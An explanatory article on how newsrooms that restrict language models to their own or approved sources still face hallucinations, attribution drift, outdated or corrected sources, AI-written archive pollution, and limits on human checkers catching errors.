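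Limiting the search to a station's own articles would have prevented other failures. Answers for Czech Radio cited a website that Czech military intelligence had designated as a source of Russian disinformation, and other chatbot answers relied on a Reddit thread and an eBay listing.

The journalists also rated whether each answer separated opinion from fact, which is close to a measure of attribution drift. They found significant problems in 6% of answers, ranging from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. One Copilot answer stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but the source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra.

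A model can also attribute an opinion to the broadcaster that reported it. In one answer, Gemini included the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader Viktor Orbán, and in another it attributed an economist's praise of the chip company Nvidia to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Any newsroom that uses its own articles as the source runs this risk, because every opinion quoted in them appears under the newsroom's name.

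These rates do not carry over to newsroom systems. The chatbots searched the open web, and the broadcasters chose the free versions because the public uses them. A newsroom can choose another model, limit it to a fixed collection of sources and ask for three sentences from one press release. The broadcasters were also judging products that use their journalism and may draw audiences away from them. On the other hand, they did not pick questions to trip up the chatbots, and their questions included fewer fast-developing stories, which newsrooms cover every day, than the BBC's earlier study did.

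The results may have improved since. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the earlier test.

The closest thing to a later round is a repeat of the study in Poland by the readership research organisation PBC. It presented similar results in January 2026, according to its own *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026). The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

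### Supplying the documents

Giving the model the documents is a stronger restriction than telling it where to look. In the TikTok test, Hagar and colleagues supplied 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to one for the arguments in a single Supreme Court case, with testimonies and page numbers.

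They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it produced 10 answers, while Gemini and NotebookLM produced 15 each. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained hallucinations. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for each of the other two.

The paper seems to have swapped the counts behind the 40% for Gemini and ChatGPT, though the percentage is correct for both tools either way. It lists 4 faulty answers of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the tool with only 10 answers. The paper's other figures support this reading. Faulty answers contained on average 4 hallucinations from Gemini, 3 from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT. If the counts are swapped back, the three tools had 6, 2 and 4 faulty answers respectively, for a total of 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 hallucinations. The paper calls five hallucinations "alarming" and gives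 their share as 14%, which matches a total of 36. The counts as printed would give a total of 31 and a share of 16%.

NotebookLM's lead could partly be luck. If all 40 answers had been equally likely to contain a hallucination, NotebookLM would have produced two or fewer of the 12 faulty ones about 7% of the time.

If NotebookLM's lead is real, its cause is uncertain. Hagar and colleagues attribute it to the product's explicit citations. Retrieval alone cannot explain it, because ChatGPT also retrieved passages. Gemini received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at full size. The products also differ in their models and settings, so the test cannot separate the effect of the citations from the effects of these other differences.

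A smaller collection did not always help. For one question, the researchers asked for a comparison between the Supreme Court opinion and a Washington Post article, and every sample included both documents. ChatGPT and Gemini still hallucinated at every collection size tested. A newsroom that limits its model to ten good articles has less to check, but the model may still summarize them inaccurately.

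Half of the hallucinations were "moderate" in the paper's terms, meaning false but plausible. Most were overinterpretation or attribution drift. Hedging does not fix attribution drift. If a draft says that TikTok "is seen as" a threat, the reader still does not know who sees it that way. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to ask whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, and who made each claim. In the Mill Bridge draft, asking who made the claim would have led to Councillor Dane.

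One researcher rated all 40 answers. A second might have drawn the line between fair summary and overinterpretation differently, and nobody measured how often two raters would agree. The answers were also research summaries on a single topic, so the 13% figure can't be used to estimate how many bulletins would contain an error. The researchers ran the test in July and August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT. Companies have since released newer models, so an editor choosing a system in late 2026 should test it on her own stories rather than rely on these percentages.

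### A closed system with traceable citations

The search system for investigative reporters limited its sources more strictly, searching only a local collection, and provided better citations, with a citation key for every claim. It ran entirely on a laptop. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert tested it with three small models, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used one collection of 64 articles and reports about AI's environmental impact and another of 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen.

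The system summarised the collection, planned several lines of search, wrote a report on each, scored the reports, and then merged those that passed into a final text. The researchers checked the claims in the separate reports, gave each hallucination 1, 2 or 3 points for severity, and averaged the points per report.

Qwen scored 1.83 for the AI collection and 1.00 for the golf course, the equivalent of one or two minor hallucinations per report. GPT-OSS did almost as well for the golf course, with 1.50, but scored 22.50 for the AI collection. Even if all its hallucinations there were critical, a score of 22.50 would mean more than seven per report.

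All of GPT-OSS's citations nevertheless led to real passages, and cited passages supported 92% of its claims. The researchers found support for 100% of Gemma's claims, yet its hallucination score was 8.57. The support rate must have missed many hallucinations, perhaps because they carried no citation. An editor who checked the references would have found few problems and missed the worst errors.

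In the AI collection, GPT-OSS often referred to documents and facts that were not in its search results. Hagar and colleagues suggest that these came from its training data, which probably included much more about AI's environmental impact than about permits for a Scottish golf course. If so, the model brought in outside material even though the technical limit on its input worked.

Models do worst on obscure facts such as birthdays when they work without documents, but famous subjects may be riskier when documents are supplied, because the model has learned more about them that it can mix in. If so, source restriction would be relatively safe for a story about Mill Bridge and risky for one about a head of government. This is a conjecture based on one model and two collections, which also differed in document type and task.

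Merging the reports added errors. Qwen, the most reliable of the three models, introduced two severe hallucinations and one invalid citation when it merged the golf course reports. Existing false claims also passed unchanged into the final text, because the scoring stage assessed relevance and coverage but not truth, and the system could not correct them.

Each time a model rewrites a statement, it can introduce a mistake. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of staying faithful in each rewrite, and no later stage repairs mistakes. After three rewrites, the chance that it is still faithful is 0.98³, or about 94%. A text with 20 statements would then contain about one unfaithful statement on average, compared with 0.4 after a single rewrite. The Australian Radio Network's traffic system also passes information from one agent to the next, but it compares the script with the source data, which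 can catch a mistake that the reporters' system would have passed on.

When a search found no relevant documents, the small models Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported this instead of making up a result, which matters a great deal in a newsroom. The chatbots in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Summaries and podcasts from finished news

Some products give the model only finished news to shorten or present aloud. This is about as narrow as source restriction gets, but it has not kept false news from reaching the public. Apple's iPhone software used AI to condense groups of notifications into a line or two. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts that falsely stated that the man charged with murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

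A year after the BBC's complaint, the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the paper's own journalism into audio. Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing*, which draws on reporting by the news site Semafor, describes tense exchanges between senior newsroom leaders and the product team. Critics at the paper said the podcast was full of errors and hallucinations, while its defenders saw errors as part of launching a new product. The podcast was still available in the Post's app in June 2026. The dispute is good evidence that drawing on the paper's own articles did not keep the podcast accurate, but it does not establish an error rate.

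Converting news to audio adds steps after retrieval. In Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, the computer scientist Parsa Hejabi explains that these systems typically extract the main information, decide what to emphasise, write a script with transitions and conclusions, and generate a voice. The system may invent connecting details when it writes the script, and attribution can disappear as the text gets shorter. The voice can also add an emotion absent from the article.

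For the same piece, journalists listened to podcasts that NotebookLM had made from their own stories. Gabriela Flores had written about two infrastructure projects in New York for a local paper, The Wave. The podcast concentrated on one of them and, she said, "sort of took the perspective of the protesters". It also described the area that a proposed train line would serve as "isolated", which she said was untrue. NotebookLM had the lowest hallucination rate in the TikTok test, but there it was answering questions. Turning a single article into a lively conversation leaves more room for additions. The journalists' test, from 2026, was informal and did not measure an error rate, but it shows that shifts of emphasis and unsupported descriptions had not disappeared since mid-2025.

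The Post also offers "Ask The Post", a chatbot that uses the paper's journalism to answer questions. The Post's technology arm, Arc XP, made the chatbot and plans to supply a version to other publishers. In *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*, Joey Marburger of Arc XP told Straight Arrow that people once worried such a tool would hallucinate, and that "that's literally the whole product — to not do that". He is describing a design goal for a product his company wants to sell. A publisher thinking of buying it could ask him how often the chatbot makes unsupported statements and how Arc XP measured this.

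Forbes drew a different lesson from the Post's podcast. In May 2026 it launched a five-minute daily briefing that software builds from summaries by Forbes's own writers. Lauren Soni, who runs product and technology there, told Digiday that a person checks every episode before it goes out. The Post would struggle to do the same, because Forbes makes one version a day while the Post's listeners choose their own topics, hosts and length. With any three of ten topics, four hosts and three lengths, there would be 1,440 possible versions a day.

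## What happens when the approved source is wrong, old or incomplete?

A faithful draft is only as true as its sources, and a newsroom's website contains mistakes, outdated notices and gaps.

A calculation with assumed figures gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 98% of the model's statements are faithful to their sources and 99% of the source statements are true. Neither figure comes from a newsroom. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of statements that are both faithful and true is

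0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

If errors are also independent from one statement to the next, the chance that a bulletin of 20 statements contains none is

0.9702²⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Nearly half the bulletins would therefore contain an error. With a perfectly faithful model, the share without errors would rise to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The remaining 18% would have errors that nobody could find by comparing the bulletins with their sources.

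In practice errors tend to cluster, as in the TikTok test, where faulty answers contained about three hallucinations each. The assumed figures give an average of 0.6 errors per bulletin however the errors are distributed. If each faulty bulletin contained three errors, only one bulletin in five would be faulty. But a wrong press release can affect several bulletins if the station uses it at seven, eight and nine o'clock.

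### Mistakes on the site and late corrections

On 25 May 2025 the Telegraph published an article on its website about a family who earned £345,000 a year and said private school fees had put an end to their five holidays. The photographs were stock images, and the paper later admitted it could not verify the details. The Poke's *The correction to this Daily Telegraph ‘private school fees’ story* (2026) reprints the findings of the press regulator IPSO. The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours but did not publish its apology until 18 June.

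The complaint did not concern AI, but a model using the Telegraph's site as its source portal that day could have summarised the article faithfully, with working citations.

Removing an article from the website does not necessarily remove it from the model's collection. Retrieval software often works from its own copy, which may keep the article until somebody deletes it or the software updates its index. Even a quick update may come after the software has retrieved the source for a draft. If the software retrieves the council's press release at half past six and the council publishes a correction at a quarter to seven, the draft and the copy beside it on the duty editor's screen will both have the old date. A second retrieval just before the seven o'clock bulletin would catch the error.

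Corrections made without a formal notice are harder to pass on. In April 2026 Taiwan's Liberty Times reported a confrontation between two politicians that had been invented by an AI tool a reporter used to transcribe audio. According to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*, the newspaper revised the story and its headline and later acknowledged the error in a brief statement, but it issued no formal correction notice. Software that relies on such notices to find corrected articles would have missed this one.

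If the old and new versions both remain in the collection, the model needs a way to tell which is current. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever version came second. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the models chose the corrected wording 93% of the time, and the four larger ones did so at least 99% of the time.

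The labels made the task easy, and legal wording differs from news wording. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, and used an AI model to classify the corrections. Still, newsrooms can easily add a visible correction label, and the larger models in this test could use it.

### Old articles returned as current

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that cosine similarity ignores dates, so a search that relies on it barely distinguishes a policy with a 30-day limit from the amended version with a 60-day limit.

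In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. Their search engine held both current and old articles. When it ignored age, its top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents reduced the outdated figure to 50%, but it also reduced the current figure to 70%.

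Preferring recent articles therefore has drawbacks, partly because a document's date does not tell you how long each fact in it remains true (*NuggetIndex*, 2026). An article from 2019 may still give the correct weight limit for Mill Bridge, while a closure notice published on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested what models do when given both current and outdated information. They supplied the current date and the date of each passage, and told the models to prioritize the latest information. With one current passage and two that lacked the answer, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered correctly 93% of the time. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 81% and raised the share of wrong answers from 4% to 15%. Putting the newest passages first helped this model but made the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B worse, so a newsroom that changes its model would have to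 test the order of passages again.

Those models date from 2024, but more recent work found a similar weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policies where the correct answer had changed. They first asked each model without any documents, kept the questions it answered correctly, and then supplied one outdated document. In a comparison of prompts, a Llama model abandoned its correct answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These percentages come from only about 50 questions per model, but GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document.

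Newsrooms use much the same instruction to keep a model to its approved sources. It helps keep invented details, such as a lorry, out of the draft, but it may also make the model report yesterday's closure as if it were still in force. For local news, the model usually has no correct answer of its own, so it depends even more on the document.

Ahmed and colleagues found a partial remedy. In a second test, they kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. That alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For a newsroom, this means each notice needs an end date as well as a publication date.

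### Articles that disagree

Two articles can disagree because one is outdated or false, but both may also be right about different things. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a test of 500 questions that mixes these cases. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The correct answers are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name, while a doctored document gives 1998. Each question came with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 were false or irrelevant.

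The best existing method in the test, using Llama 3.3 70B, had an exact-match score of only 32.6 out of 100. Newer models may do better. All the existing methods did worse when some correct answers had many more supporting documents than others. News sites often have this imbalance. For example, eight articles may repeat the first casualty figure after an accident, and only the ninth may have the figure the hospital later confirmed.

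Wang and colleagues improved results by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate their answers. In a newsroom, it may be more useful for the software to show the editor that two articles disagree, since she can call the hospital to check.

### Stories and voices that are missing

A model restricted to a newsroom's own articles leaves out what the newsroom missed. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the UK's referendum on leaving the European Union, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that the newsroom "missed Brexit". He thinks its staff did not see how angry half the country was because they all lived in and around London. This is one person's recollection of a time before newsrooms used language models, but a model limited to that newsroom's coverage could have summarised it faithfully and still left out the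 anger.

Smaller gaps are easier to handle if the software detects them. Factchequeado (2026), a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, says its chatbot forwards questions it cannot answer to the editorial team, which researches them and publishes the results. This helps only when the software finds no answer. If someone asks whether Mill Bridge is open to ambulances, the software may instead base its answer on an article about cars.

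Press releases, by contrast, leave things out because their writers represent one side. The council's release does not mention Councillor Dane's accusation of neglect, so a faithful draft based only on the release gives only the council's account. Reporters who check such drafts against the release, as at Newsquest, could compare every sentence without discovering that someone disagrees. Adding "the council says" tells listeners whose account they are hearing, but it does not give them Dane's. To include his or her account, the station would need a rule that a press release cannot be the only source for a disputed matter.

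### AI-written articles that become sources

Suppose the radio station publishes Tuesday's faulty draft on its website, including the sentence "Years of neglect have closed Mill Bridge". A careful comparison with the original article would have revealed the attribution drift. On Wednesday the software retrieves the published item and the model repeats the sentence. Comparing the new draft with its source will no longer reveal the error, because the sentence now matches an approved source.

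Straight Arrow's *These newspapers are using reporters' names on AI-written articles*, citing TheWrap, reports that McClatchy, publisher of the Miami Herald and other regional papers, uses AI to turn its old articles into new ones and keeps the original reporters' bylines. If these AI-written versions enter an archive, software cannot use the byline to exclude them.

Cleaning up an archive is slow. A Futurism investigation, summarised in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), reported that the digital network Brown Brothers Media had published a huge number of AI-generated articles under fake bylines. The company told Futurism that it had stopped using invented contributors in May 2026 and begun removing or correcting the older articles. This review was still going on in September. Any newsroom that had approved these sites as sources would have to search its own archive for copies of the articles.

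AI-written articles can also crowd out others in search results. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added 20 AI-written articles one at a time. At the end, AI had written 67% of the documents but about 80% of those in the top ten results. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 67% and 71%.

The AI-written articles were correct more often than the original pages, so AI authorship alone is no reason to call a document unreliable. But the model wrote them by combining those pages, and it had instructions to make them rank well. An ordinary news article may not rank as well. An editor who checked only accuracy would not notice that most of her sources now came from the same ten pages.

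The range of answers can also narrow. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch, turned the answers into articles, and gave these back to the models as sources. After several rounds, the models in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations gave essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in a control without the models' own articles.

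Druck and Smith, who work for the company Graphite Growth, left out factual questions and did not simulate other writers adding new articles. In a newsroom, reporters keep adding new material, which should slow the process. The more likely risk is that bulletins about a long-running story will keep having the same angle because earlier bulletins had it.

### Looking after the collection

Factchequeado's Chat Migrante shows the work that a closed collection of sources requires. The WhatsApp chatbot, launched in March 2025, answers questions about US immigration in Spanish, using government information and the organisation's own articles. Factchequeado (2025) says that an editorial team reviewed this material and updates the database weekly. The Reuters Institute adds that Factchequeado negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier, Botalite, and runs its own evaluations every two weeks.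 Neither account gives an error rate.

Weekly updates do not fit well with the "real-time information" promised in the launch announcement. If a rule changes an hour after an update and nobody intervenes, the chatbot may give the old rule for almost a week. If changes were spread evenly over time, the average delay would be three and a half days. That delay may be acceptable for an explanation of visa types, but not for a new deadline. A traffic bulletin needs updates within minutes.

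For Monday's press release about Mill Bridge, the radio station would need to keep the following up to date:

- The dates on which the council issued the release and somebody last confirmed it.
- A correction flag, with a link to the new version, which also reaches drafts already waiting for broadcast.
- An expiry time, perhaps six on Tuesday morning, after which the software stops using the release for current news until somebody renews it.
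- Its origin, so that the software can tell a press release from staff reporting or an AI-written summary.
- The name of the person who must renew, correct or withdraw it.

Expiry can work well when a newer fact clearly replaces the old one. In tests with changing software facts, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that a model required to answer gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval, but only 0% to 3% of the time when a system removed outdated values before the search. Expiry is harder to apply to news, because a reopened bridge can close again and a reporter may want to know when it last closed. The station should therefore keep expired articles in a separate, searchable archive for questions about the past.

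Regular tests should include a recently corrected article, an expired notice and a story the site never covered. The editor also needs to count refusals. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out that a system can give fewer outdated answers just by declining more often, which makes it less useful.

### Traceability and independent confirmation

A well-kept collection makes errors easier to trace. If the date of 14 May proves wrong, the editor can follow the citation to the press release, remove it from the collection and, if the software keeps a log, find every other draft that used it. The editor can't do this for a statement that the model produced from its training.

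The station loses independent confirmation. Suppose a source is wrong about a given fact 1% of the time. Two sources that learned the fact independently would both be wrong in about 1 in 10,000 cases. Five articles that all copied the date from the council's release would all be wrong in 1 in 100 cases, yet a draft that cites all five would look well confirmed.

The Indian news site Scroll has been introducing News Atom, a system that labels each sentence of its journalism with its provenance and attribution. Similar labels at the radio station could show the editor that all five articles relied on one press officer. The editor would still have to call the engineers to find out whether the press officer typed the right month.

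## How many errors can a human checker catch?

How many errors a checker catches depends on what she compares the draft with, how well she knows the story and how many other drafts are waiting. Researchers have rarely measured this with journalists. The most useful figures are one Norwegian editor's estimates and results from experiments in medicine and psychology.

### Reading, comparing and confirming

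The quickest check is to read the draft on its own and ask whether it makes sense, which takes seconds for a radio item such as the one about Mill Bridge. The editor will notice a reopening date that has already passed, or a bridge that is closed in one sentence and open in the next. But she has no reason to question the invented lorry, because lorries do strike bridges. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that hallucinations are especially difficult to detect when they are plausible and fit the context.

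The style of the text doesn't help a checker find errors either. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from news written by people, even when the machine was a small model. They judged who wrote the text and how authentic it seemed, without a source to check it against.

Comparing each claim with the source takes longer but finds more errors. The editor can check that the press release supports each statement in the draft, which exposes the lorry. She can also go through the release and ask whether leaving out a fact would mislead anyone, which exposes the missing access for pedestrians and cyclists. It is easy to do only the first check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the checker has to recognise what is absent. The editor also has to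 judge which omissions matter, since a three-sentence item must leave out most of the release.

Independent confirmation means going to someone who knows the facts first-hand, or looking at the bridge.

| Error in the draft | Reading for sense | Comparing with the source | Confirming independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry that no source mentions | Only if it seems implausible | Yes | Yes, if the editor asks about the cause |
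| A wrong date copied from the release | Only if the date is impossible | No | Yes |
| A closure notice that is out of date | Only if the editor happens to know | No, unless the source has an expiry time | Yes, if she calls shortly before broadcast |
| An accusation stated as fact, or a misleading omission | Sometimes | Yes, if she checks who made each claim and what is missing | Not reliably |

A checker who calls the council still has to read the release. The Norwegian local paper Fjell-Ljom has used language models on hundreds of items since January 2026, including summaries, press releases and story drafts. Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, one of its editors, and a colleague write in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that the models made up quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context and drew conclusions with more certainty than the sources justified.

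When the paper asked a language model to summarize the minutes of a meeting, it several times included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The quotations were not exactly wrong in content, but nobody had said the words. An editor who called a participant to check the facts might have had every one confirmed and still published an invented quotation. She would have found the problem by comparing the summary with the minutes.

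Checking a single item, however carefully, cannot reveal some faults. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that you can tell whether translation software uses male pronouns too often from 10,000 translated texts, but not from one. Similarly, if a model usually leads with the council's view, each bulletin may be defensible, and only someone who looks at a month of them will see the pattern.

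### When the checker wrote the story

Christoph Trattner, a professor of information science in Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. None had measured it. The most detailed answer reported in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) came from Bergens Tidende, a regional daily whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own each day. The newspaper does not currently let AI write these stories, but AI writes a short version of each finished one, which the reporter checks first and then an editor.

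Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave these estimates:

- The reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version.
- The editor's check adds a minute or two.
- Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.
- About one short version in ten needs a fix.

On these figures, the reporter saves roughly one to five minutes a story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day for the whole paper if it runs 15 to 20 stories. The editor's time affects the comparison only if she would not have read a handwritten version anyway. In that case, the two checks together could take four minutes, which is longer than the fastest summary takes to write by hand.

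The estimates come from one editor who works with the system. Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, are partners in his research centre and help fund it, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

Even if the estimates are right, "one in ten" is the share of versions that staff think need fixing. It excludes errors they overlook, so we cannot calculate from it what share of errors they catch. A careless checker would report fewer fixes. The editor says the usual problems are clumsy grammar and summaries that miss what the reporter considers the main point, and that hallucinations "almost never" occur.

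Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She meant AI-generated content in general, whereas the Bergen editor meant summaries of articles that reporters had just finished. Trattner suggests that the narrower task may produce fewer errors, that a checker who knows the material may find them faster, or both. A newsroom could tell these explanations apart by giving the same summaries to the reporters who wrote the stories and to colleagues who did not, and comparing the errors each group found.

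The reporters will probably do better because, like Hannah Drown at Cleveland.com, they can recognise a changed word or a missing fact from memory. A colleague would first have to learn the story from the article.

An older test of AI tools suggests how long this learning takes when nobody has already done the work. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* compared AI and human summaries of transcripts from local government. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the tools took about a minute. But the tools' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones. An editor who had not followed the meeting would need much of those three to four hours to find out which facts were missing. The best-performing tool was ChatGPT-4o, so current models may leave out less.

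Trattner compares the newspaper with offices, where people often have to check documents they did not help write. In a survey of 1,150 American employees by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, employees estimated that each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Knowing the material cannot explain the whole difference in time, because these are self-estimates and office documents are usually much longer than a news summary.

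Because the reporter knows the story, she may miss some errors. If she misheard the reopening date, the summary will match her memory and her article, and she will approve it. She may also overlook a vague sentence that would confuse a listener, because she knows what she meant. In the extra minute, the editor could catch the vague sentence, but probably not the wrong date.

### Automation bias

People who check a machine's output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking, even when contradictory information is available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment with radiologists.

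Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

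Every radiologist could see the image while reading the suggestion, much as a duty editor might have the press release open beside the draft. So having the source on screen does not guarantee that a checker will use it independently. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

The comparison with news is loose. Rating a mammogram requires a difficult judgement, whereas an editor can search a press release for the word "lorry". The system was also simulated, and its 30% error rate on the later images was much higher than a newsroom would tolerate.

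Other medical evidence is more encouraging. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original figure. These reviewers had good reason to expect errors, because the unreviewed notes had so many. An editor who has approved 50 accurate traffic bulletins in a row has less reason to expect an error in the next one.

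### The experiments on "cognitive surrender"

The most extensive recent evidence on how people respond to wrong answers from a language model comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a working paper by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. Their three experiments, with a small additional online sample, had 1,372 participants in total.

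Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. The researchers used adapted versions because so many people know this puzzle.

Participants with access to AI could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Each answer came with a short explanation, and participants were free to ignore its answers.

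In the first experiment, run in a laboratory with 359 people, those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with AI answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave measure the gap between the AI's good and bad answers with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

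h = 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315 ≈ 0.81.

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large. Across all three experiments, the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were about 16 times higher when the AI was right. This estimate comes from a model that allows for differences between people and questions. In the first experiment, people gave a little more than twice as many correct answers when the AI was right, not 16 times as many.

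Access to AI also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they encountered more faulty answers. A checker's confidence is therefore poor evidence that her check worked. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), 77% of respondents in a survey of more than 2,000 American workers said they now check AI-assisted work more carefully than other work, but the survey did not test how many errors they caught.

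The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy on questions with AI from 51.9% to 38.9%. The experiment found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad, but it reduced their ability to find the right answer for themselves. When they consulted a faulty AI, they rejected its answer and gave the correct one only 6.2% of the time.

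In the third, with 450 people online, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they looked up, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, but still followed more than half. In the rewarded group, 64.2% were right on a question they had to answer alone, compared with 45.5% when they had access to a faulty AI.

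The findings apply less directly to editors than to "anyone managing people", for whom Wharton Executive Education (2026) says they have "significant implications". The participants wanted help with puzzles whose wrong answers feel right, and the AI was wrong about half the time. An editor's job is to doubt the draft, and an editor usually has the source and may learn a particular model's tendencies over months. People who consulted the AI may also have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest, so the 79.8% cannot be used to estimate how often people in general would accept a false statement. The comparison between right and wrong AI answers is more reliable, because the answers people could see were chosen at random.

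Newsrooms need an experiment that gives working editors a mixture of sound and faulty drafts under a normal deadline, supplies the sources, and counts the errors left at sign-off. Very few experiments have involved journalists or editors, and none of the error rates above comes from one. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Nigerian company Media Trust Group, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot" because they want the tool to get things done quickly. His concern is consistent with Shaw and Nave's results, but it is an impression of one newsroom and does not show how many errors got through.

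### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If one draft in 50 contains an error, a checker who approved every draft without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Each check that finds no error gives her a little more reason to hurry through the next.

Psychologists have found that people watching for infrequent signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. People searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, also tend to miss a larger share than they do when targets are common. Much of this research used displays and images, so an editor cannot use it to estimate how many false sentences she will miss after an hour of reading. It does suggest that she will catch a larger share of the errors in error-filled practice drafts than in her everyday work.

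Automation bias and declining attention can occur separately. The radiologists accepted wrong suggestions even though these were frequent, and a proofreader can lose concentration on a text that no machine wrote. With a good language model, the two may reinforce each other, because a long run of correct drafts bores the checker and also gives them a sensible reason to trust the model.

### Too many drafts for one person

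Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff now go through AI output with a "fine-tooth comb", including text they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. This was tiring staff, so Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output they are expected to review. The Reuters Institute does not say what the limit is or whether staff found more errors afterwards.

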